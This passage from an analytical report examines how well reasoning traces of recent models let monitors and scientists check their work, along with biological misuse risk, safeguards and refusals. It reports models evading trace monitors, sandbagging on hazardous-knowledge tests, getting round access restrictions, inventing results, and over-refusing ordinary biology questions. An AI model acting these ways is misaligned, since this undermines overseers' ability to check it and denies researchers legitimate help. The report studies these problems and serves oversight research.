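Monitorability can apparently fall without such a penalty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease compared with earlier models, although the company is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning traces. OpenAI measures monitorability by how much of the misbehaviour in test runs a monitor catches. The monitor is given only the trace, only the model's actions and their results, or all of these. Even with all of these, it did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to a passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

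Two changes may help explain the fall. Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read, and it has more control over what it writes in its trace. OpenAI found that these two abilities rose together, but it is still investigating why. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its trace than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test didn't yet exist.

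When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, including when it deliberately did badly on a test. But OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. Evasion may therefore be mostly limited to tasks that a model can do with little or no written reasoning. In biology, a long data analysis would usually produce plenty of reasoning to check, while a quick judgment about which of two hypotheses to rank higher might produce almost none.

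OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the monitor relied on the models' reasoning and may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. If it detected 80% of Sol's cases but only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra. Tests based on actions are more convincing. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get round a warning or access restriction in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. However, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at xhigh effort and 50.6% at max, so its good behaviour in tests may not fully carry over to real work.

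Monitoring a model's actions can make up for some of the gaps in its trace. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious without the trace. But it is hard to tell from actions alone whether a model did badly on purpose or by mistake. If a biology agent leaves out an important variable, its code looks the same either way. Correct statements in a trace can also be misleading. In one subset of traces from simulated security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra considered the limits of its task every time but still often went beyond them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

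### What long explanations do to readers

At maximum effort on GeneBench-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 33,200 tokens per problem. That is roughly 25,000 words of English, which would take more than an hour and a half to read at a normal pace and longer to check. Checking could still be worthwhile for a single important analysis, since an expert would need 10 to 40 hours to do the work from scratch, but few people could check hundreds of answers this way.

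The full trace often isn't available. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, a Gemini model's reasoning may come with an optional summary, but the full reasoning is provided only in encrypted form. A summary is quicker to read, but it can leave out the step that went wrong. A reader who notices a gap can't tell whether it is in the reasoning or only in the summary.

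Palod and colleagues tested whether traces and other explanations help people recognise wrong answers. They recruited high school graduates and gave each one eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with DeepSeek R1's answers, four of which were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw the answers with a different kind of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
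|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7 | 46.9 |

People who saw the reasoning trace accepted more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, so their judgments were somewhat more accurate overall, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The researchers conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, which is a stronger claim than these results support. People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong ones, but each figure is based on about 100 judgments, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance.

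People judged answers less accurately when they rated the reasoning trace as helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they rated the trace as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes a larger experiment, in which 752 people decided which job candidates to hire with advice from a reasoning model. In the second half, participants also saw a rating of each candidate's personality, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. Participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw long reasoning. The extra rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 points when they saw no reasoning,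 but by only 15.0 points when they saw long reasoning.

These effects are small, and hiring is very different from biology. But biologists often know things that a model doesn't, such as that a freezer failed over the weekend or that one technician's samples always look different. A convincing trace could lead them to give that knowledge too little weight.

The evidence on length is mixed. Brief and long reasoning had about the same effect in the hiring experiment. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That study used much older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and tested explanations written for the reader, which may be why length mattered more. Expertise may not fully protect people from trusting wrong answers. *Beyond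 Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations led people to defer to GPT-4 even when its recommendations were wrong. The paper suggests requiring users to answer a question, such as why the recommendation might be wrong, before they can accept it.

### Rerunning code and checking intermediate results

When an agent analyses data, its code produces the numbers, so a scientist can check the code without trusting the reasoning trace. Rerunning the code shows whether it gives the reported result. This would expose many invented results, like those that some agents submitted on BixBench3. But a script that generates placeholder values would reproduce the same values when rerun, so the scientist also has to confirm that the code reads the original data.

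Rerunning code won't reveal a poor choice of method. In the carrier-screening problem from GeneBench-Pro, an agent that pools all the control samples gets the same falsely reassuring answer every time. Rerunning the code also doesn't test claims the agent took from the literature.

Checks on intermediate results can catch some of these mistakes before later steps build on them. An agent comparing male and female mice can check that genes on the Y chromosome are active only in the samples labelled male, which would reveal many swapped labels. It can also run its whole analysis on simulated data with a known answer, or shuffle the labels and check that the effect disappears. These checks take little effort, and they work even if the reasoning trace doesn't accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

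Explanations in ordinary prose are harder to break into testable parts than structured ones. Jang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mechanistic Reasoning in Virtual Cells*, have a model write biological explanations as structured chains of events, so that evidence can support or contradict each event. For example, a model might propose that a drug blocks an enzyme, which weakens a signal, which stops cells from dividing. A scientist can then look for evidence on each link separately.

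Such checks can still miss a step that the model left out. According to *Reasoning4Sciences*, clinicians read traces partly to find omissions, such as a failure to check whether the patient should avoid a drug before including it in a treatment plan. Readers need a list of what the analysis should contain, or must already know what belongs in it, to find these omissions.

### Repeated runs and shared errors

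A scientist can also run the model several times and see whether the results agree. This works well for random slips. If each run has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of five runs will be right 84% of the time.

The method in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps* (2026) applies the same idea to individual steps. It keeps the steps that many traces share and filters out the rest. It can also restore a step that one trace skipped, if the others included it. The method relies on any given error being absent from most traces. It would keep an error that most traces share, and it could discard an unusual but correct insight.

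Shared errors can make agreement misleading. Suppose a model is run five times on each question. On 20% of questions, it has learned something false that leads every run to the same wrong answer. On the other 80%, each run is right 85% of the time, independently of the others. A single run is then right 68% of the time overall. Someone who assumed that the runs were fully independent would calculate that an answer given by all five was about 98% likely to be right. But all five runs give the right answer on about 35% of questions and the same wrong answer on 20%, so a unanimous answer is right only 64% of the time, slightly less often than the answer from a single run.

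In biology, separate runs of an AI model can make the same error for many reasons. For decades, researchers published results on cell lines that were really HeLa, a fast-growing line of cervical cancer cells that had contaminated their cultures. Any model that learned from those papers could repeat their mistakes in every run. A different company's model might well do the same, because it probably trained on much of the same literature. A mislabelled data file or a misleading prompt can also cause the same error in several runs.

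It is more useful to change whatever the runs have in common than to add more runs of the same kind, which won't solve this problem. For example, a researcher could use a dataset from another laboratory or a method that relies on different assumptions. If the result still holds, the agreement is much stronger evidence.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model can read a long trace in minutes, and it judges answers well when it only has to compare them with a known answer. For *From Small to Large* (2026), a medical expert reviewed 50 verdicts by a model judge and fully agreed with 49. The expert rated the other as borderline because the judge had accepted "DNA damage" where the answer key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA.

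Reviewing the steps is harder than reviewing the final answer. The model reviewer in *From Scores to Steps* agreed with experts on 97.8% of final answers, but on only 78.3% of the steps where a model had to extract the right values. This matters in biology too, because taking the wrong value from a table or figure can make an analysis wrong even if all the later arithmetic is correct.

Even a good reviewer produces many false alarms on a long trace. Suppose a trace has 50 steps, two of them wrong, and the reviewer flags 90% of wrong steps and 5% of right ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 wrong steps and 2.4 right ones. Checking about four flagged steps instead of all 50 would still save a scientist a lot of time, but a single flag is not enough reason to reject the analysis.

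A reviewer may also share the first model's false beliefs, especially if both come from the same company. Giving it access to outside evidence should help. The reviewer in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches for medical evidence as it works through a reasoning trace, and its judgments count in a vote among several answers. Searching can correct a false belief if the evidence it finds is sound, but not if the published studies are wrong or nobody has studied the question.

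### Stated uncertainty

A model's stated confidence can also help people decide where to look for mistakes, though it doesn't identify any particular one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, people were less confident in an answer when the model's explanation included "I am not sure". *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier research in which confidence scores improved medical diagnosis. In its own experiment, explanations that pointed to specific evidence increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%.

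The benefit depends on whether the model's stated confidence is accurate. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answers and confidence raised people's accuracy from 62.4% to 69.9%, but it raised their confidence from 68.5% to 84.5%, so they became more overconfident. Long reasoning could make this worse if a model uses it to justify a wrong answer, as gpt-oss-20b did when it invented support for its first guess.

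A laboratory can test a model's confidence on past questions with known answers. Of the answers the model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Asking for a separate estimate at each step also helps, because small doubts add up over a long analysis. Checking can start with the steps where confidence is lowest, though a model can be as confident in a false claim as in a true one.

### Replication in the laboratory

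A new experiment can catch an error that every model shares, because its result doesn't depend on what the models have learned. It is also the slowest and most expensive check, so it makes sense to use the others first. Laboratories need some independence too, because two groups that work with the same contaminated cell line can get the same wrong result and take it as confirmation.

Replication also tests whether an effect occurs more directly than it tests the explanation for it. A drug may slow the growth of leukaemia cells, as a model predicted, but by poisoning cells in general rather than blocking the proposed target. Anthropic's scientists confirmed that the repeats in ART produce RNAs, but the system's function is still unknown.

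To check the reasoning, a laboratory has to test a step on which competing explanations disagree. In the mouse-brain project, repeating the original experiment could confirm that losing *Dctn1* makes cholesterol genes more active, but it would not test the agents' explanation that cholesterol transport is faulty. If cholesterol were spread normally through the cell, that explanation would probably be wrong even though the original observation was right.

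## Long reasoning and the risk of biological misuse

Trained biologists can struggle to tell sound reasoning from a convincing mistake, and an untrained person who wants to cause harm would find it even harder. How much an AI model could help such a person depends on how often the model is right and whether the person would notice when it is wrong. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources alone. Longer reasoning could increase uplift by making a model's advice more accurate, but only at steps where bad advice is the obstacle.

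### Why the same abilities serve medicine and misuse

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial research and deliberate harm. Gene therapies, for example, often use a harmless virus called AAV to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. OpenAI tests how well its models predict which altered versions of AAV's shell will still package properly. Good predictions would save gene therapy researchers a lot of trial and error, but OpenAI also treats the test as an indirect measure of design skills that someone could use to cause harm.

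The practical skills needed for medicine and for misuse overlap even more. A vaccine researcher whose cell culture keeps dying and an attacker with the same problem would ask much the same question, and a model that can work out the cause could help either. Developers can't easily withhold this ability from attackers without removing it for medicine too, so many safeguards depend on who is asking and why.

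OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. It rates a model "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the full engineering cycle without a person. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical, based partly on these four tests.

| Test | Original score (%) | Score with refusals counted as right (%) | Threshold (%) |
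|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| Troubleshooting published protocols | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

The thresholds come from experts' scores on the same tests. OpenAI counts refusals as right answers to get a cautious upper limit, since a model that refuses a question may well be able to answer it. Counting refusals this way matters most for the 60-question test of hands-on knowledge. Astra's two scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Without the refusals, Astra scores 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. The large gap between the two scores mainly reflects that Astra refuses more than earlier models did.

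For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four tests of how well a model predicts experimental results, and Astra scored below the limit on all of them. On the AAV test it scored 0.528, below the 0.600 that would have raised concern. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529. OpenAI calls these limits preliminary. It also says that laboratory studies with novices might eventually change its conclusion about the High threshold, because the tests measure what a model knows, not what a person could do with that knowledge.

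### Novices working on computer-based tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much AI models help novices with biology tasks done at a computer. They compared novices who could use AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with novices who had only the internet.

The study had two groups of participants. Ten people without a science background answered sets of difficult biology questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience each stayed in one condition and usually did one longer coding task. The time limit ranged from 1.5 hours for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

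Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper reports a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models. Experts without AI scored 22.2%.

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores available, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on tests like VCT. Extra time can't explain the uplift from using models, since the internet-only novices had just as long, but it may explain part of the lead over experts. The results on question sets also come from only ten people, too few to show much about how novices differ from one another.

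Novices got no uplift from models on one long virology task. They scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants did not need help finding it.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of basic molecular biology methods, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but people who can't judge an answer may reject a correct one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The novices' lead is hard to interpret because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online.

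Novices were overconfident in both conditions. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. In real work, someone who is sure of a wrong answer would carry on with it.

### Novices in the laboratory

In 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little experience of lab work tried to complete hands-on laboratory tasks modelled on a virology workflow. About half could use AI models with the developers' safety classifiers switched off, and the others had only the internet.

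The models made no clear difference to the main result. About four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with about five people without them (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the comparison. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better, so the trial can't rule out that models doubled the success rate.

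Some people took the result as proof that hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge, is a strong barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation for the research institute RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. They reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and looked closely at one cloning task, in which participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and which method to use before doing any laboratory work.

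| Stage of the cloning task | People with models |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Made the intended products | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people as choosing correctly because they had asked for the right pieces. Many of them had also asked for wrong pieces, and then used those in the laboratory. If all 56 are counted as starting the laboratory work with a sound plan, only 21% of them succeeded at it. Only 29 people actually started with a sound plan, so the success rate in the laboratory was as high as 41%.

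Choosing the DNA pieces required no laboratory skill, and the sequences contained the information needed to choose them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 often gave wrong advice at this step. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and they are much better at answering badly written questions, which novices are especially likely to ask.

### What wrong advice implies about newer models

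The reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring. If novices failed partly because the models misled them, their failure is weaker evidence that they would fail with accurate advice. If all 60 people who asked for materials had received the right plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

That would double the number of successes, but 35 people would still have failed in the laboratory. The estimate may be too high, because the people who chose correctly were perhaps more careful there too, or it could be too low if newer models are also better at working out why an experiment failed. Only a new trial with newer models can settle this, and it would need to be larger to detect a modest effect on the full series of tasks.

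More accurate advice should help most when the work has several steps, because the chances of success at each step multiply, as they do across the decision points of a data analysis. If three independent steps each had a 20% chance of success, only 0.8% of people would complete all three. Doubling each chance to 40% would raise this to 6.4%, although most people would still fail.

Mistakes that novices can't detect limit uplift, but developers and governments can't count on that limit to last. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more broadly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience. Active Site's low success rates show that inexperience was still a serious obstacle for most people within eight weeks, but not how long it would hold back someone with more time, some training or a skilled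 partner.

Researchers could measure the effect of longer reasoning by giving the participants' original questions to one model at several effort levels. Choosing DNA pieces from sequences in the prompt is limited by compute, so more reasoning should help if the participant gave the model enough context.

### Agents compared with experts

Some tests measure what an agent can do by itself, without a novice. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software tools and three computer-based tasks. For comparison, they paid biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience to do the same tasks without AI, allowing up to five hours per task. The biologists spent 175 hours in total. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit.

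| Task | Experts' average | Models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces that join correctly | 0.33 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.51–1.00 |
| Getting past checks on DNA orders | 0.22 | 0.39–0.78 |

The last row covers only four models because the others refused all or nearly all attempts. Models did worst on this task, which has no published method to follow.

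The experts' scores probably understate their ability. Liu and colleagues set each task as a coding problem, whereas a biologist designing DNA would normally use a dedicated program or work by hand. Some experts lost marks through programming mistakes even though all of them had at least two years' experience with Python. The comparison shows that agents are better at this kind of task in this format, but it doesn't show that they are better biologists.

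The robot task provides some evidence that success on a computer can carry over to the laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort wrote instructions for a real robot, which joined harmless DNA correctly in all three experiments. A person set up the equipment and gave the model any error messages until the instructions ran. The model did better with the real robot than in the simulated version, where it often failed to check its work thoroughly despite having the software to do so. Feedback from failed attempts may have helped more than further reasoning would have.

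SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a model that OpenAI released on November 17. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT, compared with 21.6% for experts and 3 points above GPT-6 Astra. It improved slightly on a test about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology methods and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological ability.

When asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from their papers, a version of the model without biological safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the tools' published performance. It scored 69.8% on a harder test of getting past DNA order checks, where the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.8%.

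SecureBio helped write most of the tests in this section, and OpenAI uses some of them in its own reports. Using the same tests makes results easier to compare across models, but a flaw in one test could affect several apparently separate assessments.

### The choice of effort level

A risk test should estimate the most a model could do for a determined user, so it needs to give the model the advantages such a user would have. Testing at low reasoning effort can greatly underestimate what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate on GeneBench-Pro, for example, was nearly eight times as high at maximum effort as with no reasoning. If a dangerous skill improved that much, whether the model was judged safe could depend on the effort setting used in the test. Testing without tools can also lead to underestimates, since code and search greatly improve results on tasks such as DNA cloning.

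Outside testers often use high reasoning settings. Liu and colleagues ran every model at the maximum effort or token budget its developer supported, and SecureBio ran its question sets on GPT-5.5 at xhigh. These choices are sensible for estimating a model's peak ability, but scores at lower settings would also be useful. If dangerous skills appeared only at the highest settings, a developer could reserve those settings for users it had vetted.

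OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) comes closest to such a comparison because it includes results for GPT-5.5 Pro, which has about ten times the computing budget. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.5 Pro on tests of virology and biological threats, subjects that its extra biology training did not target. More test-time compute can therefore matter more for risk than general training in biology. But Pro mode does more than lengthen one reasoning trace, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of reasoning effort alone. In 2025, OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests for the pro version of GPT-5, because it considered the ordinary reasoning version's results a strong guide.

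Even a test at maximum effort can miss some of a model's ability. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since longer runs, better prompts or further training might bring out more. A user could also make many attempts. If each has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. Repeated attempts help most when software can show which one worked. A novice who has to test each one in a laboratory may run out of time, money or materials before finding one that works.

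A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. This shows that testers might not notice if a model hid its abilities, but not that Astra would do so without being told to.

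Readers often can't judge such choices because developers describe their tests incompletely. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM reporting standard. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

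### What a high score leaves open

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests treating a safety test like any other experiment, by asking what it measured and which claims that supports. Each VCT question lists four to ten statements, and a model has to pick out exactly the true ones, so random guessing would succeed at most 1 time in 16. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a newer version that is harder to answer through shortcuts. These results are strong evidence that the model knows a lot about virology troubleshooting.

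High scores on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) are limited evidence that a person with the model could do the work. According to Zhang and colleagues, a leading reasoning model had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on VCT by 2025. Yet in a laboratory trial that summer, models from the same period did not clearly improve people's performance on the full series of tasks. VCT gives a model a complete description of the problem, while a novice may not realise which details matter or that anything has gone wrong.

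A test's scoring can also be misleading. OpenAI is retiring a test in which models design DNA to attach to certain proteins, because another AI model scores the designs. A high score could mean that the designs work, or that the model being tested has learned to copy the scoring model's mistakes. OpenAI is also retiring a second test, in which some versions of a model worked out from a label in the software that exactly one of the five options was right.

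The risk from experts is harder to measure than the risk from novices, because an expert can recognise bad advice and needs help with less. SecureBio had three of its scientists talk to early versions of GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours. The models usually withheld practical detail but offered general direction. SecureBio judged that this probably limits uplift for novices but might still help experienced people, for example by suggesting where to focus their research. One model also proposed a set of experiments that closely matched an unpublished study, and honest scientists benefit from the same kind of help.

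### Safeguards on models that reason at length

When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI adds safeguards at several levels. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate programs called classifiers check for hazardous content and can block it even if the model would have answered. OpenAI can also look at a user's account. According to its summary of GPT-6 Astra's safety, the model can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

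SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show why more than one level of safeguards is useful. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests in the harder test of getting past DNA order checks. Earlier models had refused all of them under similar conditions. SecureBio reported the problem before the release, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had always blocked every request. Working classifiers would therefore have stopped ordinary users from getting this help from the early version, but the model itself would have offered little protection if the classifiers had failed.

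A model that reasons at length might work through hazardous details in its trace before deciding not to give them in its answer. Showing users only a summary of the trace can keep those details from them, but it also makes outside checking harder. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, up to 80% of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. If as many were missing in a biological test, outside testers would have much less evidence of what the model was trying to do.

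OpenAI offers the GPT-Rosalind models to legitimate researchers through what it calls trusted access. It checks an organisation's identity, purpose, research oversight and security before approving it. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 doesn't refuse sophisticated biology questions that ordinary models may refuse, though OpenAI trained it to refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI looks for misuse after the model has answered and can withdraw access, but it doesn't use automatic monitors to block answers as the model writes them.

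With this approach, much of the protection comes from vetting customers rather than judging each question. It suits long research tasks, which a false alarm could interrupt halfway through, but it depends heavily on good vetting and on each customer controlling its staff's accounts. Since September 2026, OpenAI has offered the latest GPT-Rosalind models, currently GPT-Rosalind-6, to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends trusted access to developers of biological defences and some government partners, on the grounds that defenders need tools as powerful as the threats they face.

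### Whether more reasoning makes refusals more reliable

OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models follow safety rules and resist attempts to get round them. This is plausible, since a model with time to think may recognise a harmful purpose that isn't obvious from the wording. On ABC-Bench, the prompt for the task about DNA order checks didn't reveal the purpose of the result, but several models recognised the danger and refused.

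However, other models did the same task at their maximum effort without refusing. A model that reasons longer has more opportunity to apply a rule, but it may not do so if its training hasn't taught it that the rule applies. Similarly, an update to GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards raised its refusal rate from 2.1% to 100%, and SecureBio doesn't attribute the increase to longer reasoning.

A refusal can also be incomplete. In some of SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5's answers began with a refusal, then offered a supposedly safer alternative that still answered part of the original request. On one task, the model included a refusal in every run but still earned marks. A test that only counts refusal statements would make such a model look safer than it is. More reasoning could help the model detect the problem, or it could produce a longer and more useful alternative.

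SecureBio's BioTIER test would be a good way to find out which happens. It has 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. Testers could run one model on both sets at every effort level, checking the content of its responses as well as whether it refused. Both sets are needed because a model that became more cautious about everything would score better on the harmful prompts and worse on the harmless ones. Until such results exist, it makes sense to test safeguards at low effort too, as OpenAI did in its August 2026 update, since a model may be least careful when it reasons least.

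### The cost to legitimate biologists

Safeguards can easily block more legitimate work than misuse, because so few people intend harm. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology questions come from people who intend harm, and that a very accurate classifier flags 99% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It will flag 99 harmful questions and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its flags will be false alarms.

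*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes one researcher's experience of this. In September, Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, wrote a question about preparing patient samples for DNA sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5, at high effort, refused to answer it on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered it at the same effort level, as did all the other models in the comparison. Quick graded Opus 5's answer 75%.

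The same test includes a rare comparison of one model at two effort levels on a biologist's own question. Quick scored Kimi K3's answer 75% at high effort and 85% at maximum effort. With only one question and one grader, this is very weak evidence that the extra reasoning helped. The refusal matters more to a working scientist, because a model that won't answer isn't useful at any effort level.

The researcher who published the comparison also found Claude's refusals erratic. In one week, a version of Opus refused a basic question about DNA structure but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Such inconsistency makes it hard to plan a long analysis around a model, and refusing textbook questions does little to prevent harm.

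Anthropic tells users whose sessions it flags that Opus 5.5 has stronger safeguards because it is more capable, and acknowledges that these "can sometimes flag biology-research-adjacent work". OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handles harmful ones more safely. Liu and colleagues recommend restricting help with getting past DNA order checks for all users, but offering help with DNA design and robot programming in tiers based on who the user is.

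Tiered access helps only researchers who qualify for the right tier. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* invites applications from organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements and from academic laboratories at US universities. A small laboratory elsewhere may find it harder to qualify, even if its work is just as legitimate. If it can't, it has to use general models, which are more likely to refuse its questions.
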